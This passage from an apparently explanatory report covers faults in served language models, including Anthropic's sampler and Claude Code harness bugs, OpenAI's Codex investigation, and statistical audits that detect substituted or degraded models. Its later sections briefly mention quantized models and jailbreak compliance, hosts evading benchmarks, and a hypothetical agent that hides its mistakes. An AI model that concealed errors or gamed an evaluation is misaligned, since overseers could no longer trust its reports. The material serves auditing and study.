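Zhipu found that it could detect the errors using speculative decoding, which its servers already use to generate text more quickly. A faster method guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model accepts or rejects the guesses. The text was probably garbled if the model rejected nearly all of them, and probably repeating itself if the model accepted nearly all of them, since repetition is easy to guess. Zhipu's monitoring now stops an answer when the model accepts too few or too many guesses.

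According to the summary, the main fix cut the error rate from over 0.001% of requests to below 0.0003%. That starting rate is far lower than 3 to 5 in 10,000, perhaps because the higher rate came from a test system that the engineers had deliberately overloaded, but the summary doesn't explain the difference. Even at 0.001%, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce about a thousand bad answers daily.

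ChatGPT's failure on 20 February 2024 was obvious compared with these cases. Inquirer's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) describes nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, and ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* reported that the problem seemed to be specific to GPT-4. According to OpenAI's status log, staff identified the issue seven minutes after announcing an investigation, and ChatGPT was back to normal about seven and a half hours after the announcement. Gizmodo's account puts the recovery more than sixteen hours after it.

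OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) says that an "optimization to the user experience" introduced the bug, and that the model then "chose slightly wrong numbers" for its tokens. Token numbers are only labels, so a slightly wrong number can mean an unrelated word. OpenAI's more technical explanation is that kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on GPUs, gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the kernels calculated the wrong probabilities or picked the wrong tokens from correct probabilities. It also doesn't say what share of traffic was affected or why its tests missed the bug. One likely reason is that the tests ran on other GPU configurations.

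### A workaround that hid a second bug

The third Claude bug of 2025 was in the sampler and could remove the most probable token from the list of candidates. Anthropic describes this bug in more detail than the others.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that their TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. They added a workaround for that case and later traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computed its probabilities in BF16, but part of the TPU natively uses the more precise FP32, and the compiler could switch some operations to FP32 to save time. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore compare different numbers.

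A toy example shows how a token can disappear this way. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.72, and a greedy sampler keeps only tokens whose probability is at least as high as the maximum. If the sampler finds the maximum in FP32, it gets 0.72. If it then looks at the token's stored value in BF16, it gets 0.71875, because that is the nearest number BF16 can represent. Since 0.71875 is less than 0.72, the top token fails the test. (Anthropic doesn't say that its code made this exact comparison.)

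In late August 2025, engineers deployed new sampling code that dealt with the precision problem. They believed they had fixed the root cause, so they removed the December workaround, which had also been hiding a different error.

To save time, the sampler used an approximate version of top-k. This version can, by design, get the least probable of the k tokens wrong, which should hardly affect the text. But a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results and leave out the most probable token. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

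With the invented numbers for the Peru question, losing "Lima" would leave only "The" and "Cusco", even though the weights would still give "Lima" the highest probability. The sampler would rescale the remaining two probabilities to about 95% and 5%, so "Cusco" would come up about once in 21 requests instead of once in 75.

The bug was very hard to pin down because, according to Anthropic, it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Engineers confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5, a small Claude model, and rolled back the change there on 4 September. User reports then led them to roll it back for Opus 3 on 12 September. They never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, to be safe. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many requests the bug affected.

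Anthropic's tests missed these bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a sampler picks one bad word in a long solution to a maths problem, the model may still reach the right answer. A benchmark that grades only the final answer will then record a success, even though a user who reads the whole solution would see the bad word. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could inspect, especially those that nobody had reported.

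Anthropic concluded that the precision mismatch of December 2024 was expected behaviour under the compiler's default setting, so the mistake was in the sampling code, which relied on matching precision. The faulty top-k results were a compiler error, much like the case Floridi and colleagues describe in which a compiler garbles a correct program. Both were execution faults in the served model. Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, which its engineers found was no longer too slow to use.

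### Changes around the model in Claude Code

Another wave of complaints about Claude came in spring 2026, this time mostly from programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes. All three were in the harness, the software that builds the model's prompts, keeps its history and runs its tools. Cowork, another Anthropic product, uses the same harness.

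| Change | Dates in 2026 | What users noticed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers | Configuration change |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | Execution fault in the harness |
| Limits on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Configuration change |

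Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Claude Code had used "high" effort by default, but some users waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests showed that "medium" was much faster for most tasks and slightly less intelligent, so Anthropic made it the default and explained the change in a message inside the product. After users complained, the company made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default, so Anthropic went back to high effort. Its tests had already shown the small loss in intelligence, but the company misjudged how much users would mind.

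The deletion of earlier reasoning was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so on later turns the model has access to its reasons for making an edit or running a command. The servers also store a processed copy of the prompt for a while, which makes follow-up requests cheaper. That copy would be gone anyway after an hour without activity, so engineers decided to shorten the prompt at that point by removing old reasoning once.

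Instead, the software removed the model's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If a user sent a message while the model was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning for that task disappeared. The model kept working from a history that listed its actions without the reasons for them. Because the prompt kept changing, it also stopped matching the stored copies, and Anthropic thinks this is why some people reached their usage limits faster than expected.

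An observer could easily have described the model as careless or confused. The deletion doesn't look wrong by itself, since software using the harmony format for gpt-oss is supposed to remove reasoning from past turns. It was a fault in Claude Code because Claude Code was designed to remove the reasoning only once, after a long break.

The bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, the company gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and all the relevant context. The reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

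The third change added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so the line limited it to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After complaints, engineers ran a wider range of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

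That is moderate evidence at best. If you run enough tests, one will probably show a drop by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance less likely, but Anthropic doesn't name the test or say how large it was. The company also says that the instruction caused the damage in combination with other changes to the prompt.

The company does not say what share of users any of the three changes affected. It says that its API, the interface through which other companies' programs send requests to Claude, was unaffected. If so, a developer who used the API with their own prompt and a fixed effort setting should have seen no decline during the same weeks. The changes altered the text that Claude Code sent to the model and how much reasoning it requested, but left the model's weights and arithmetic the same.

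### An investigation that found no single cause

Complaints about OpenAI's Codex grew around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025, although the company's own usage and main statistics showed no decline. Tibo reports that a group of engineers then spent a working week solely on theories of what might be wrong.

OpenAI first tried to reduce what could differ between users. It moved its staff to the setup customers had and removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off). A new feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and they were soon sorting through over 100 reports a day.

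The language-switching bug was one of several small findings. The engineers tested each type of hardware and found slightly worse results on some older machines. A statistical model of user retention partly supported this finding, and OpenAI retired the machines. The engineers also compared the raw tokens that reached the model across several months of software versions, as the section on templates recommends. They found two extra newline characters around the description of the available tools and concluded that they were harmless.

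Some of the decline came from how people used Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the space the model can read, Codex asks the model to summarise it and then starts again from the summary. More and more sessions were doing this, and OpenAI's tests showed that performance got worse with each summary. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, which OpenAI advises against based on its tests. So a person could notice a real decline over several weeks even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

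The report concluded that there was no single large problem, only a combination of small faults and changes in behaviour. That may have been right, but the investigation missed at least one bug, which an outside developer describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch). From 1 October 2025, released versions of Codex deleted certain settings as a security measure before the main program started. Some programs need those settings to find fast mathematical libraries. When Codex ran these programs, they used slower code without warning.

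In one benchmark, the same calculation took 2.71 seconds with the bug and 0.24 seconds without it. The bug affected only some computers, depending on where their libraries were installed, so tests on a standard machine might never catch it. The developer reported it on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the first faulty release.

This bug may have affected what looked like the model's temperament. OpenAI's report mentions that Codex sometimes retried a task with longer and longer time limits, and attributes this to the company having designed the model to be very persistent. That may be true, but a program that has become ten times slower will also run out of time more often, and OpenAI wrote the report while this bug was still active. Nobody seems to have checked how many of those retries were caused by slow libraries.

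In May 2026, users complained about GPT-5.5 in Codex. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) quotes the head of Codex as saying that his team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance. According to the article, no full account followed, so outsiders can't tell whether the issues were in the harness, the routing or the arithmetic.

### Do companies degrade their models on purpose?

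Many users have a simpler explanation, that companies quietly make models worse to save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that in 2023 people accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and that OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports that users in 2026 guessed that Anthropic was cutting costs. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collects similar complaints from one week in August about Perplexity, DeepSeek, Codex and others.

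Complaints like these are evidence that something may be wrong. In both Anthropic cases, users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. The complaints are much weaker evidence about the cause. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, one user admitted to having no solid data, only a consistent impression that the model had stopped following instructions.

Anthropic said in 2025, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Its postmortem attributes the problems to bugs alone, in enough detail to be believable. But the denial rules out only deliberate reductions. The top-k bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, which vary with how busy the server is, and Zhipu's cache errors appeared under heavy load. A user could therefore be right that answers got worse at busy times, even if the company didn't intend it.

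The 2026 denial is harder to assess. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, and according to a company account quoted by Mint, the models themselves "didn't regress". Both statements are true if "model" means the weights. But Claude Code customers pay for the served model, and Anthropic deliberately made that worse. It chose a default effort level that scored slightly lower on intelligence in its own tests so that answers would come faster and customers would use up their limits more slowly. This is still quite different from a secret cut, because customers could switch back to high effort with one command.

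People disagree about whether Anthropic announced the change. In *Zdá se vám, že "zhloupl" váš chatbot?*, a social-media post that a Czech magazine reprinted, Bruno (2026) says the company lowered the setting without notice. Anthropic says it explained the change in the product. A user who dismissed the message without reading it might sincerely remember no announcement.

The clearest claim of deliberate substitution concerns ChatGPT. In *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, Vaughan (2026) writes that subscribers on two plans get 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours, after which the service switches them to a smaller "mini" model while the screen still shows GPT-5.5. Vaughan cites OpenAI's help pages. If the description is accurate, the switch is a configuration change that replaces the model's function with another, and OpenAI has disclosed it, though where few people look. Vaughan also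 suggests that the switch harms work in Codex, but a limit on ChatGPT messages doesn't establish that.

The published cases give plenty of support to the complaint that companies change speed, effort and prompts for commercial reasons and sometimes misjudge the effect on quality. There is little support for the claim that they secretly swap in worse weights to cut costs. However, this evidence is one-sided, because a company that had secretly degraded a model is unlikely to publish a postmortem about it.

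### What an outsider could have verified

Outsiders were best able to diagnose problems when they could read the software. The developer who found the slow-library bug could trace it to a particular change in Codex's code, demonstrate it on an ordinary computer and propose a fix, all without access to OpenAI's servers.

Records of a model's actions are also useful. Bruno reports figures, apparently from a director at the chip company AMD, showing that Claude used to read almost seven related files before changing a piece of code and later read two at most. A count like this is better evidence than an impression of laziness because other users can repeat it on their own logs. But it doesn't identify the cause, since lower effort, lost reasoning, or a change in the kind of work people gave the model could each make it read fewer files.

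Comparing different routes to the same model can help locate a fault. In March 2026, a programmer could have run the same task through Claude Code and through the API at high effort. A difference in results would have suggested a problem in the harness. In late August 2025, the stray-character and top-k bugs affected Anthropic's own API but not the cloud services of Amazon and Google, so sending the same prompts to both might have exposed them. Short tests would still miss rare faults, since if only 0.8% of requests went to bad servers, most such tests would send few or no requests to them.

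The AI Downside mentions users who found DeepSeek worse through some providers. DeepSeek publishes weights for its models, so anyone with enough hardware can test such a complaint by running the weights and comparing the results with the provider's output. Claude and GPT-5.5 have no such public reference.

Company notices are less reliable than they look. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported that the company had resolved two bugs and listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by the second. The postmortem eight days later described three bugs and said that engineers couldn't reproduce the compiler bug in Sonnet 4. It also showed that the routing fix hadn't reached every platform by the time of the notice. Other notices don't name a symptom. In its first minutes, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected parts of the API without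 saying whether the answers were slow, missing or wrong.

Every figure for the share of traffic affected in these cases, and every statement about motive, comes from the company concerned. Outsiders can't check which weights produced a response, which machine ran them or how many other people had the same problem. Someone replying in the GPT-5.5 forum thread asked users to reproduce the problem in a new chat and send OpenAI the session ID. Engineers can use the ID to look up what happened to the request inside the service, but the user can't.

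## Test a deployed model from outside

Outsiders can still test a service by sending it more requests and analysing the answers. A general quality test may need hundreds of thousands of requests to reveal a fault that a test for one symptom would probably find in a few hundred.

### Why benchmarks miss small faults

Suppose a benchmark request passes 80% of the time on a healthy server and 40% of the time on a faulty one. Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. At 0.8%, the average score would be 0.992 × 80% + 0.008 × 40% = 79.68%, a fall of 0.32 percentage points.

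To detect that fall by comparing the suspect service with a healthy one, a tester needs about this many requests to each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of size p₁ − p₂. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of requests needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

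The tester could instead look for a particular symptom, such as Thai characters in the answer to an English question. Suppose a fault affects a share ε of requests, and the symptom appears in every affected response and no others. The chance of not seeing the symptom in n requests is then (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, that chance drops below 5% at 373 requests.

| Share affected | Average score | Benchmark requests per group | Requests to find the symptom |
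|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.68% | about 247,000 | 373 |
| 16% | 73.6% | about 680 | 18 |

Real symptoms are less reliable. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a paper on services that pass requests on to other companies' models, estimates the number of requests needed as ln(1/δ) / (εq), where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the fault and q is the chance that an affected request shows the symptom. With q = 1, this is about 375 requests, almost the same as before. If only one affected request in ten shows the symptom, it is about 3,700.

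These calculations also assume that each request has an independent chance of reaching a bad server. Anthropic's routing broke that assumption, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. If a conversation never changes server, sending 373 messages in one conversation gives only a 0.8% chance of finding the fault, while spreading them over 37 conversations gives about 26%. A tester should start a new conversation for each request. If that isn't possible, the tester should count conversations instead of requests, because ten bad answers in one conversation may all result from a single assignment to a bad server.

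### Comparing two sets of answers

A tester who has no known symptom to look for can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this by asking models to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts, about ten times each, at a temperature of 1.

Their test takes two continuations of the same extract and counts the positions where both have the same token. Let A be the average count for two texts from the reference, B for two texts from the service, and C for one text from each. The distance between the two models is then

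A + B − 2C

In the simplest case, each answer is one token. Suppose the reference gives "Lima", "The" and "Cusco" 72%, 27% and 1% of the time, while the service gives them 62%, 36% and 2% of the time. Then A is 0.591, B is 0.514 and C is 0.544, so the distance is about 0.018. To check whether chance could explain a distance that large, the tester pools the two sets of answers, randomly splits the pool many times and recalculates the distance for each split.

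In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized copies and copies with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one host). The hosts claimed that all 31 served Llama models, but 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

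The test can't identify the cause of a difference. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and the published examples of its answers were less varied than the reference's. Perplexity might have changed the weights, but a sampler that ignored the requested temperature could produce the same pattern. Passing isn't conclusive either, since Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization and all its endpoints passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

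*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of distance to a model's choice of tools, which suits services that act on a user's behalf.

### Substituted models, and honest hosts that look dishonest

A host could save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing methods would detect the substitution.

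Asking a model for its name worked badly. The answers usually gave only the model's family and developer, and they often changed when a system prompt identified the model as Llama. Classifiers trained on thousands of texts from each version were about 50% accurate at telling an 8-bit copy from the original, no better than guessing. An exact-match test on greedy outputs would have failed every host, because across 100 requests the texts from various services never exactly matched those the researchers generated themselves.

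Gao and colleagues' test could detect quantized copies of large models, but its detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, when the host used the copy for only 20% of requests. On smaller models, Cai and colleagues measured a detection rate below 20% even when the host used the copy for every request. That is far lower than Gao and colleagues reported, and the reason isn't clear.

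Honest hosts choose their own default temperatures, penalties and system prompts. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that a test based on one reference configuration will wrongly flag these choices as model substitution.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore test whether any of a range of honest configurations could explain the answers. They run the claimed model's weights over each answer and calculate

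z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprisal the model predicts there, and σₜ² is the variance. For a one-token answer with the reference probabilities above, "Lima" scores −0.5, "The" 1.1 and "Cusco" 6.7.

A host's settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces individual answers with unusually high scores. So the method first finds the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. An endpoint fails if it has more of these answers than the claimed model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

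An audit used 200 requests, cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the audit's power, or chance of detecting the substitution, was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. On short answers, neither Gao and colleagues' test nor a rank-based test, which compares each answer with 100 generated locally, had any power at that rate once it had to allow for the same honest configurations. The audit's developers ran these comparisons, using their own adaptations of the older tests.

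An audit can raise false alarms if its list of honest configurations is incomplete. When Mei and colleagues left penalties for repeated tokens off the list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short answers. An auditor could have wrongly accused the developer of replacing its own model with another.

On short answers, the method failed to flag endpoints with 4-bit weights. On long answers, it almost never detected when an earlier Qwen release, served from the developer's platform, replaced some of the newer model's answers. It also needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't audit Claude or GPT. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds its references from endpoints, so it can cover those models, and estimates what share of the traffic a host has substituted. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from single-token answers,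 such as a "random" number, because each model tends to favor particular answers. Both approaches need a trustworthy endpoint to start from.

Hosts can also help prove what they run. If the host and tester share a sampling seed, the tester can make the same random draws on a trusted copy and compare the tokens. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this approach with tests of whole distributions. Some chips offer a trusted execution environment, which can certify the software and weights that a server has loaded, though certified software can still contain bugs. In Cai and colleagues' test, using this environment cut the number of tokens generated per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one.

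### Tracking a single token over time

Some services report the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these to check whether a service has changed since an earlier date. They repeatedly send the one-letter prompt "x" and request a single token. Rounding makes the log probabilities fluctuate between requests, so they average the values for each candidate token. They then compare the averages from the two dates and, as Gao and colleagues do, use random reshuffling to judge the difference.

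They tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small models. It scored an altered copy above an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a test of 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test. It could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, running the method every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

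An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year on a stable service, so Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter threshold when they monitored 189 real endpoints. Over about four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They had contacted four providers about changes they had suspected earlier. None confirmed a change, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

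Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities. The method also can't show whether the weights, software or hardware changed, and it misses faults present from the start. It is poor at finding rare faults too. With 24 requests a day, a fault that affects 0.8% of traffic would affect one request about every five days. A broken sampler might go undetected, since the reported probabilities could still be correct.

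*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the output text. It looks for "border inputs", prompts where the first output token varies even at temperature zero because two candidates are practically tied. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the prompt then always gives the same first token.

To find these prompts, they send short random inputs three times each and keep those that give different answers. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then later collect three more answers to each. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give three identical answers to one prompt a quarter of the time, but will do so for all five prompts only about once in a thousand tries.

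They found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

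The method failed for gpt-oss on Amazon's service, which hides the reasoning and therefore the first token. It might also work less well on a host that uses batch-invariant code, because the ties seem to come partly from the rounding differences that such code removes.

### When developers check other hosts

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and tests how well other companies run them. According to Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many odd benchmark scores after one release came from hosts or users choosing the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for its own API's reasoning mode, but further tests showed widespread differences between its API and other companies' APIs.

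Moonshot's Kimi Vendor Verifier first checks whether a host enforces the required settings. It then runs a five-minute image test, a broader image test, a set of tool calls, a programming test and the AIME 2025 maths problems. The long maths answers can expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. Moonshot publishes reference scores with their settings, such as 98.4% on AIME over 32 runs with up to 98,304 tokens per answer. A full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

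The tool-call test compares a host's behaviour with Moonshot AI's on the same prompts. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes checking why each reply ended and what the model sent to the tool. A copy of Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from November 2025 lists 1,958 tool calls for the company's standard endpoint and 1,703 for the host Fireworks. All 1,703 Fireworks calls were correctly formatted, so a test of the format alone would have missed the difference. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer used this verifier to debug Kimi K2 on vLLM and, as a result, advises using newer versions of the chat template.

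A host that knows the test questions could send them to a good server and everyone else's requests to a worse one, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. The tests are also likely to miss rare faults. Answering thirty AIME problems 32 times each gives 960 answers, and a fault in 0.8% of answers would affect only about eight of them. The tests also miss any bug in Moonshot's own API, because they use it as the reference.

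The verifier covers only one model family. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) tests whether quantized model files in public registries work and, when one doesn't, looks for the reason.

### From the cheapest test to the dearest

1. Read the host's changelog and status page, fix every setting you can, and send the same request in new sessions through another route or host. This costs almost nothing.

2. If users have reported a definite symptom, search for it. Start with about 370 separate sessions for a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, and use more if the symptom is intermittent.

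3. Track one token over time, using log probabilities if the service returns them and border inputs if it doesn't. This costs at most a few dollars a year at the prices above, but you need a baseline from before the trouble began.

4. If the weights are public, compare about 200 answers with what they predict. The API charges are usually under a dollar, and you also need a GPU. Use a test that allows for honest differences in settings.

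5. Run the developer's own host checks, if they exist. Kimi's take 15 hours on 16 GPUs.

6. Run a large benchmark only if you need to know how much quality has fallen. At the highest charge per request in Mei and colleagues' audits, 247,000 requests would cost about $190 per group. Those answers had at most 400 tokens, and answers of 10,000 tokens would cost roughly 25 times as much. Giving both services the same questions and counting flips, as in the section on weights, can reduce the number you need.

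A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag one healthy service in twenty, so any positive result is worth repeating with fresh requests before you publish it.

### What to record with a finding

Another tester can check a claim about a service only if the report describes both the service and the reference. The record should include the sampling details listed in the previous section but one, together with these:

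| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Service | Host, route (API, app or gateway), model name requested and returned, harness version |
| Time | Start and end of the test, with the time zone |
| Traffic | Number of requests, sessions and accounts, and the request IDs |
| Input | Exact messages, system prompt, tokenizer and template versions, and token IDs if available |
| Host's choices | Stated weight precision, default settings and penalties |
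| Reference | Weights, precision, software version, GPU type and batch size, or the trusted endpoint and date |
| Analysis | Test, threshold, false-alarm rate on a healthy service, and how many tests you tried |
| Results | All the answers, including the normal ones |

Template versions need an exact identifier, because the model's name alone doesn't show which template a host used. The vLLM advice for Kimi K2, for example, distinguishes good templates from bad ones by commit (a recorded change to the model's files). An outsider won't be able to fill in every row, and should write "unknown" where the host doesn't provide the information.

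## What the four accounts can and cannot say about these failures

Suppose a tester has found the causes of four odd replies:

- ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" because the string was a glitch token.
- A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused jailbreak prompts that the 16-bit model had complied with, because rounding had changed its weights.
- A greedy sampler gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "New York City" in eight runs out of 1,000 and "Queens, New York" in the rest, because the batch size varied.
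- A service named Cusco as the capital of Peru because a faulty sampler had dropped "Lima".

People use the simulator, shard, optimizer and circuit accounts to interpret whatever a model writes, although nobody proposed them to explain replies like these. So it matters which of these replies each account explains and which it would lead someone to misread.

### Simulators and the sampler

The simulator account distinguishes the sampler most clearly, because it separates the network from the process that samples tokens. A network that learns from existing text doesn't generate any during that training, so people add sampling later. Someone who holds this account can easily accept that when a sampler loses "Lima", the failure is not a fact about the network.

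The account also explains what happens after the fault. Once "Cusco" is in the text, the network has to continue a document in which a helpful assistant has just named the wrong capital. It may go on to describe the government buildings there, and in doing so it would be working normally. The same thing seems to have happened in the Codex replies that switched to Korean.

Quantization is harder to explain for the account, which treats the network as a law that doesn't change over time. The 4-bit Llama received the same prompts as the original, so the prompts can't explain the difference in behavior. Calling the copy another simulator is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether the copy will refuse more or less than the original. Kaya's experiments suggest that this depends on the pattern of rounding errors.

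The Feynman answers are only a small problem for this account. Both continuations were probable, and the account is about the whole range of probable texts, so a single greedy answer matters little.

This account does not explain the glitch token. Its supporters recognise that many laws could fit the same training text and still give different continuations for input that rarely appeared in it. Nothing in the training text makes "distribute" the right continuation of a request to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

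Critics have objected that a network often solves a problem directly, without simulating whoever wrote the text. Defenders answer with the narrower claim that the text is what changes from step to step and the network supplies the rule for each step. But it's unclear whether that rule includes the sampler. If it doesn't, the account covers only the model's function. If it does, every change of temperature creates a new simulator, so a claim about how "the simulator" behaves must specify the sampler settings.

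### Shards and the arithmetic of training

LessWrong's *Shard Theory* says the theory concerns "the relationship between training variables and learned values", so it can take account of faults that happen during training. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives the example of a person who presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the AI to do this, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Turner argues that reward shapes a network in this way and usually doesn't give it the goal of getting more reward. If so, what the network learns depends on the updates it actually receives, whatever its designers meant to reinforce.

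Rounding can change that update. In experiments where the sampling and training software didn't match, some updates made a token less likely when they should have made it more likely. If something similar happened to the trash-collecting AI, some presses of the button would weaken the habits they should have strengthened. Turner expects that "the setup will substantially affect which values tend to be grown", although he was discussing the choice of learning method, not numerical precision. The mismatch experiments don't show that rounding has ever given a model a particular value.

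Shard theory explains less about faults that arise after training. A shard becomes active in response to context that the network receives as input, and the batch size is not part of that input. The network also receives no information about how busy the server is, so worse answers at busy times don't show that the model has learned to cut corners under pressure.

Unlearning suggests a way to extend shard theory to quantized copies. Brief, late training makes small changes to the weights, and rounding to 4 bits can erase them. A shard theorist might therefore expect rounding to remove the most recent and most weakly reinforced dispositions first. Developers usually train refusals late, so on this view a 4-bit copy should refuse less. The Llama copy refused more, so this simple extension is wrong or at least incomplete.

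GPT-3 answered the glitch token "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk". The token hardly appeared in training, so training can't have built a response to it. The token must have set off computations that training built for other inputs. It would be a mistake to infer a hostile shard from this exchange, which gives almost no information about when GPT-3 would be hostile to an ordinary user.

### Optimizers and disturbances

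Hubinger and colleagues hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on "what algorithm it is physically implementing". Taken literally, that algorithm includes a chip's rounding errors. A looser reading is more natural, because a chess program that searches for good moves is still searching if its scores are slightly off. On this reading, most faults disturb a goal-directed system's behavior without changing its goal.

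A system with a goal should correct for a disturbance, and Anthropic found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. But a network that only predicts text could do the same, because people who write out careful solutions also notice and fix their mistakes. A better experiment would insert wrong tokens at many points and check whether the model still reaches the same result by different routes. Even a clear success would be indirect evidence, since the definition concerns what happens inside the network.

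Faults can also lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that an optimizer uses internally from its "behavioral objective", the goal that a perfect observer would infer from its actions. The two can differ when a sampler chooses the action from the network's probabilities. Suppose an agent has made a mistake, and its network assigns 72% to reporting it, 27% to asking the user what to do and 1% to hiding it. If the sampler drops the most probable option, the agent will ask about 96% of the time and hide the mistake about 4% of the time. An observer would conclude that the agent never volunteers its mistakes, although the network assigned the highest probability to reporting this one.

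The account helps separate a change of aim from a loss of skill. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that remain competent in new situations but pursue the wrong objective, such as an agent that finds red objects when it should be finding doors. Neither "Distribute" nor a quantized copy simply getting worse at maths looks like the skilled pursuit of any objective.

The case of the 3-bit reasoning model that found right answers and then abandoned them is less clear. The model may have been searching with a bad rule for when to stop. But Lotfi and colleagues shortened its reasoning just by making words like "Wait" less likely, so we needn't assume it had a different goal.

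### Circuits on a research copy

Olah and colleagues introduced circuits with evidence from an image classifier. Their three claims don't cover chat templates or token sampling, because an image classifier has neither.

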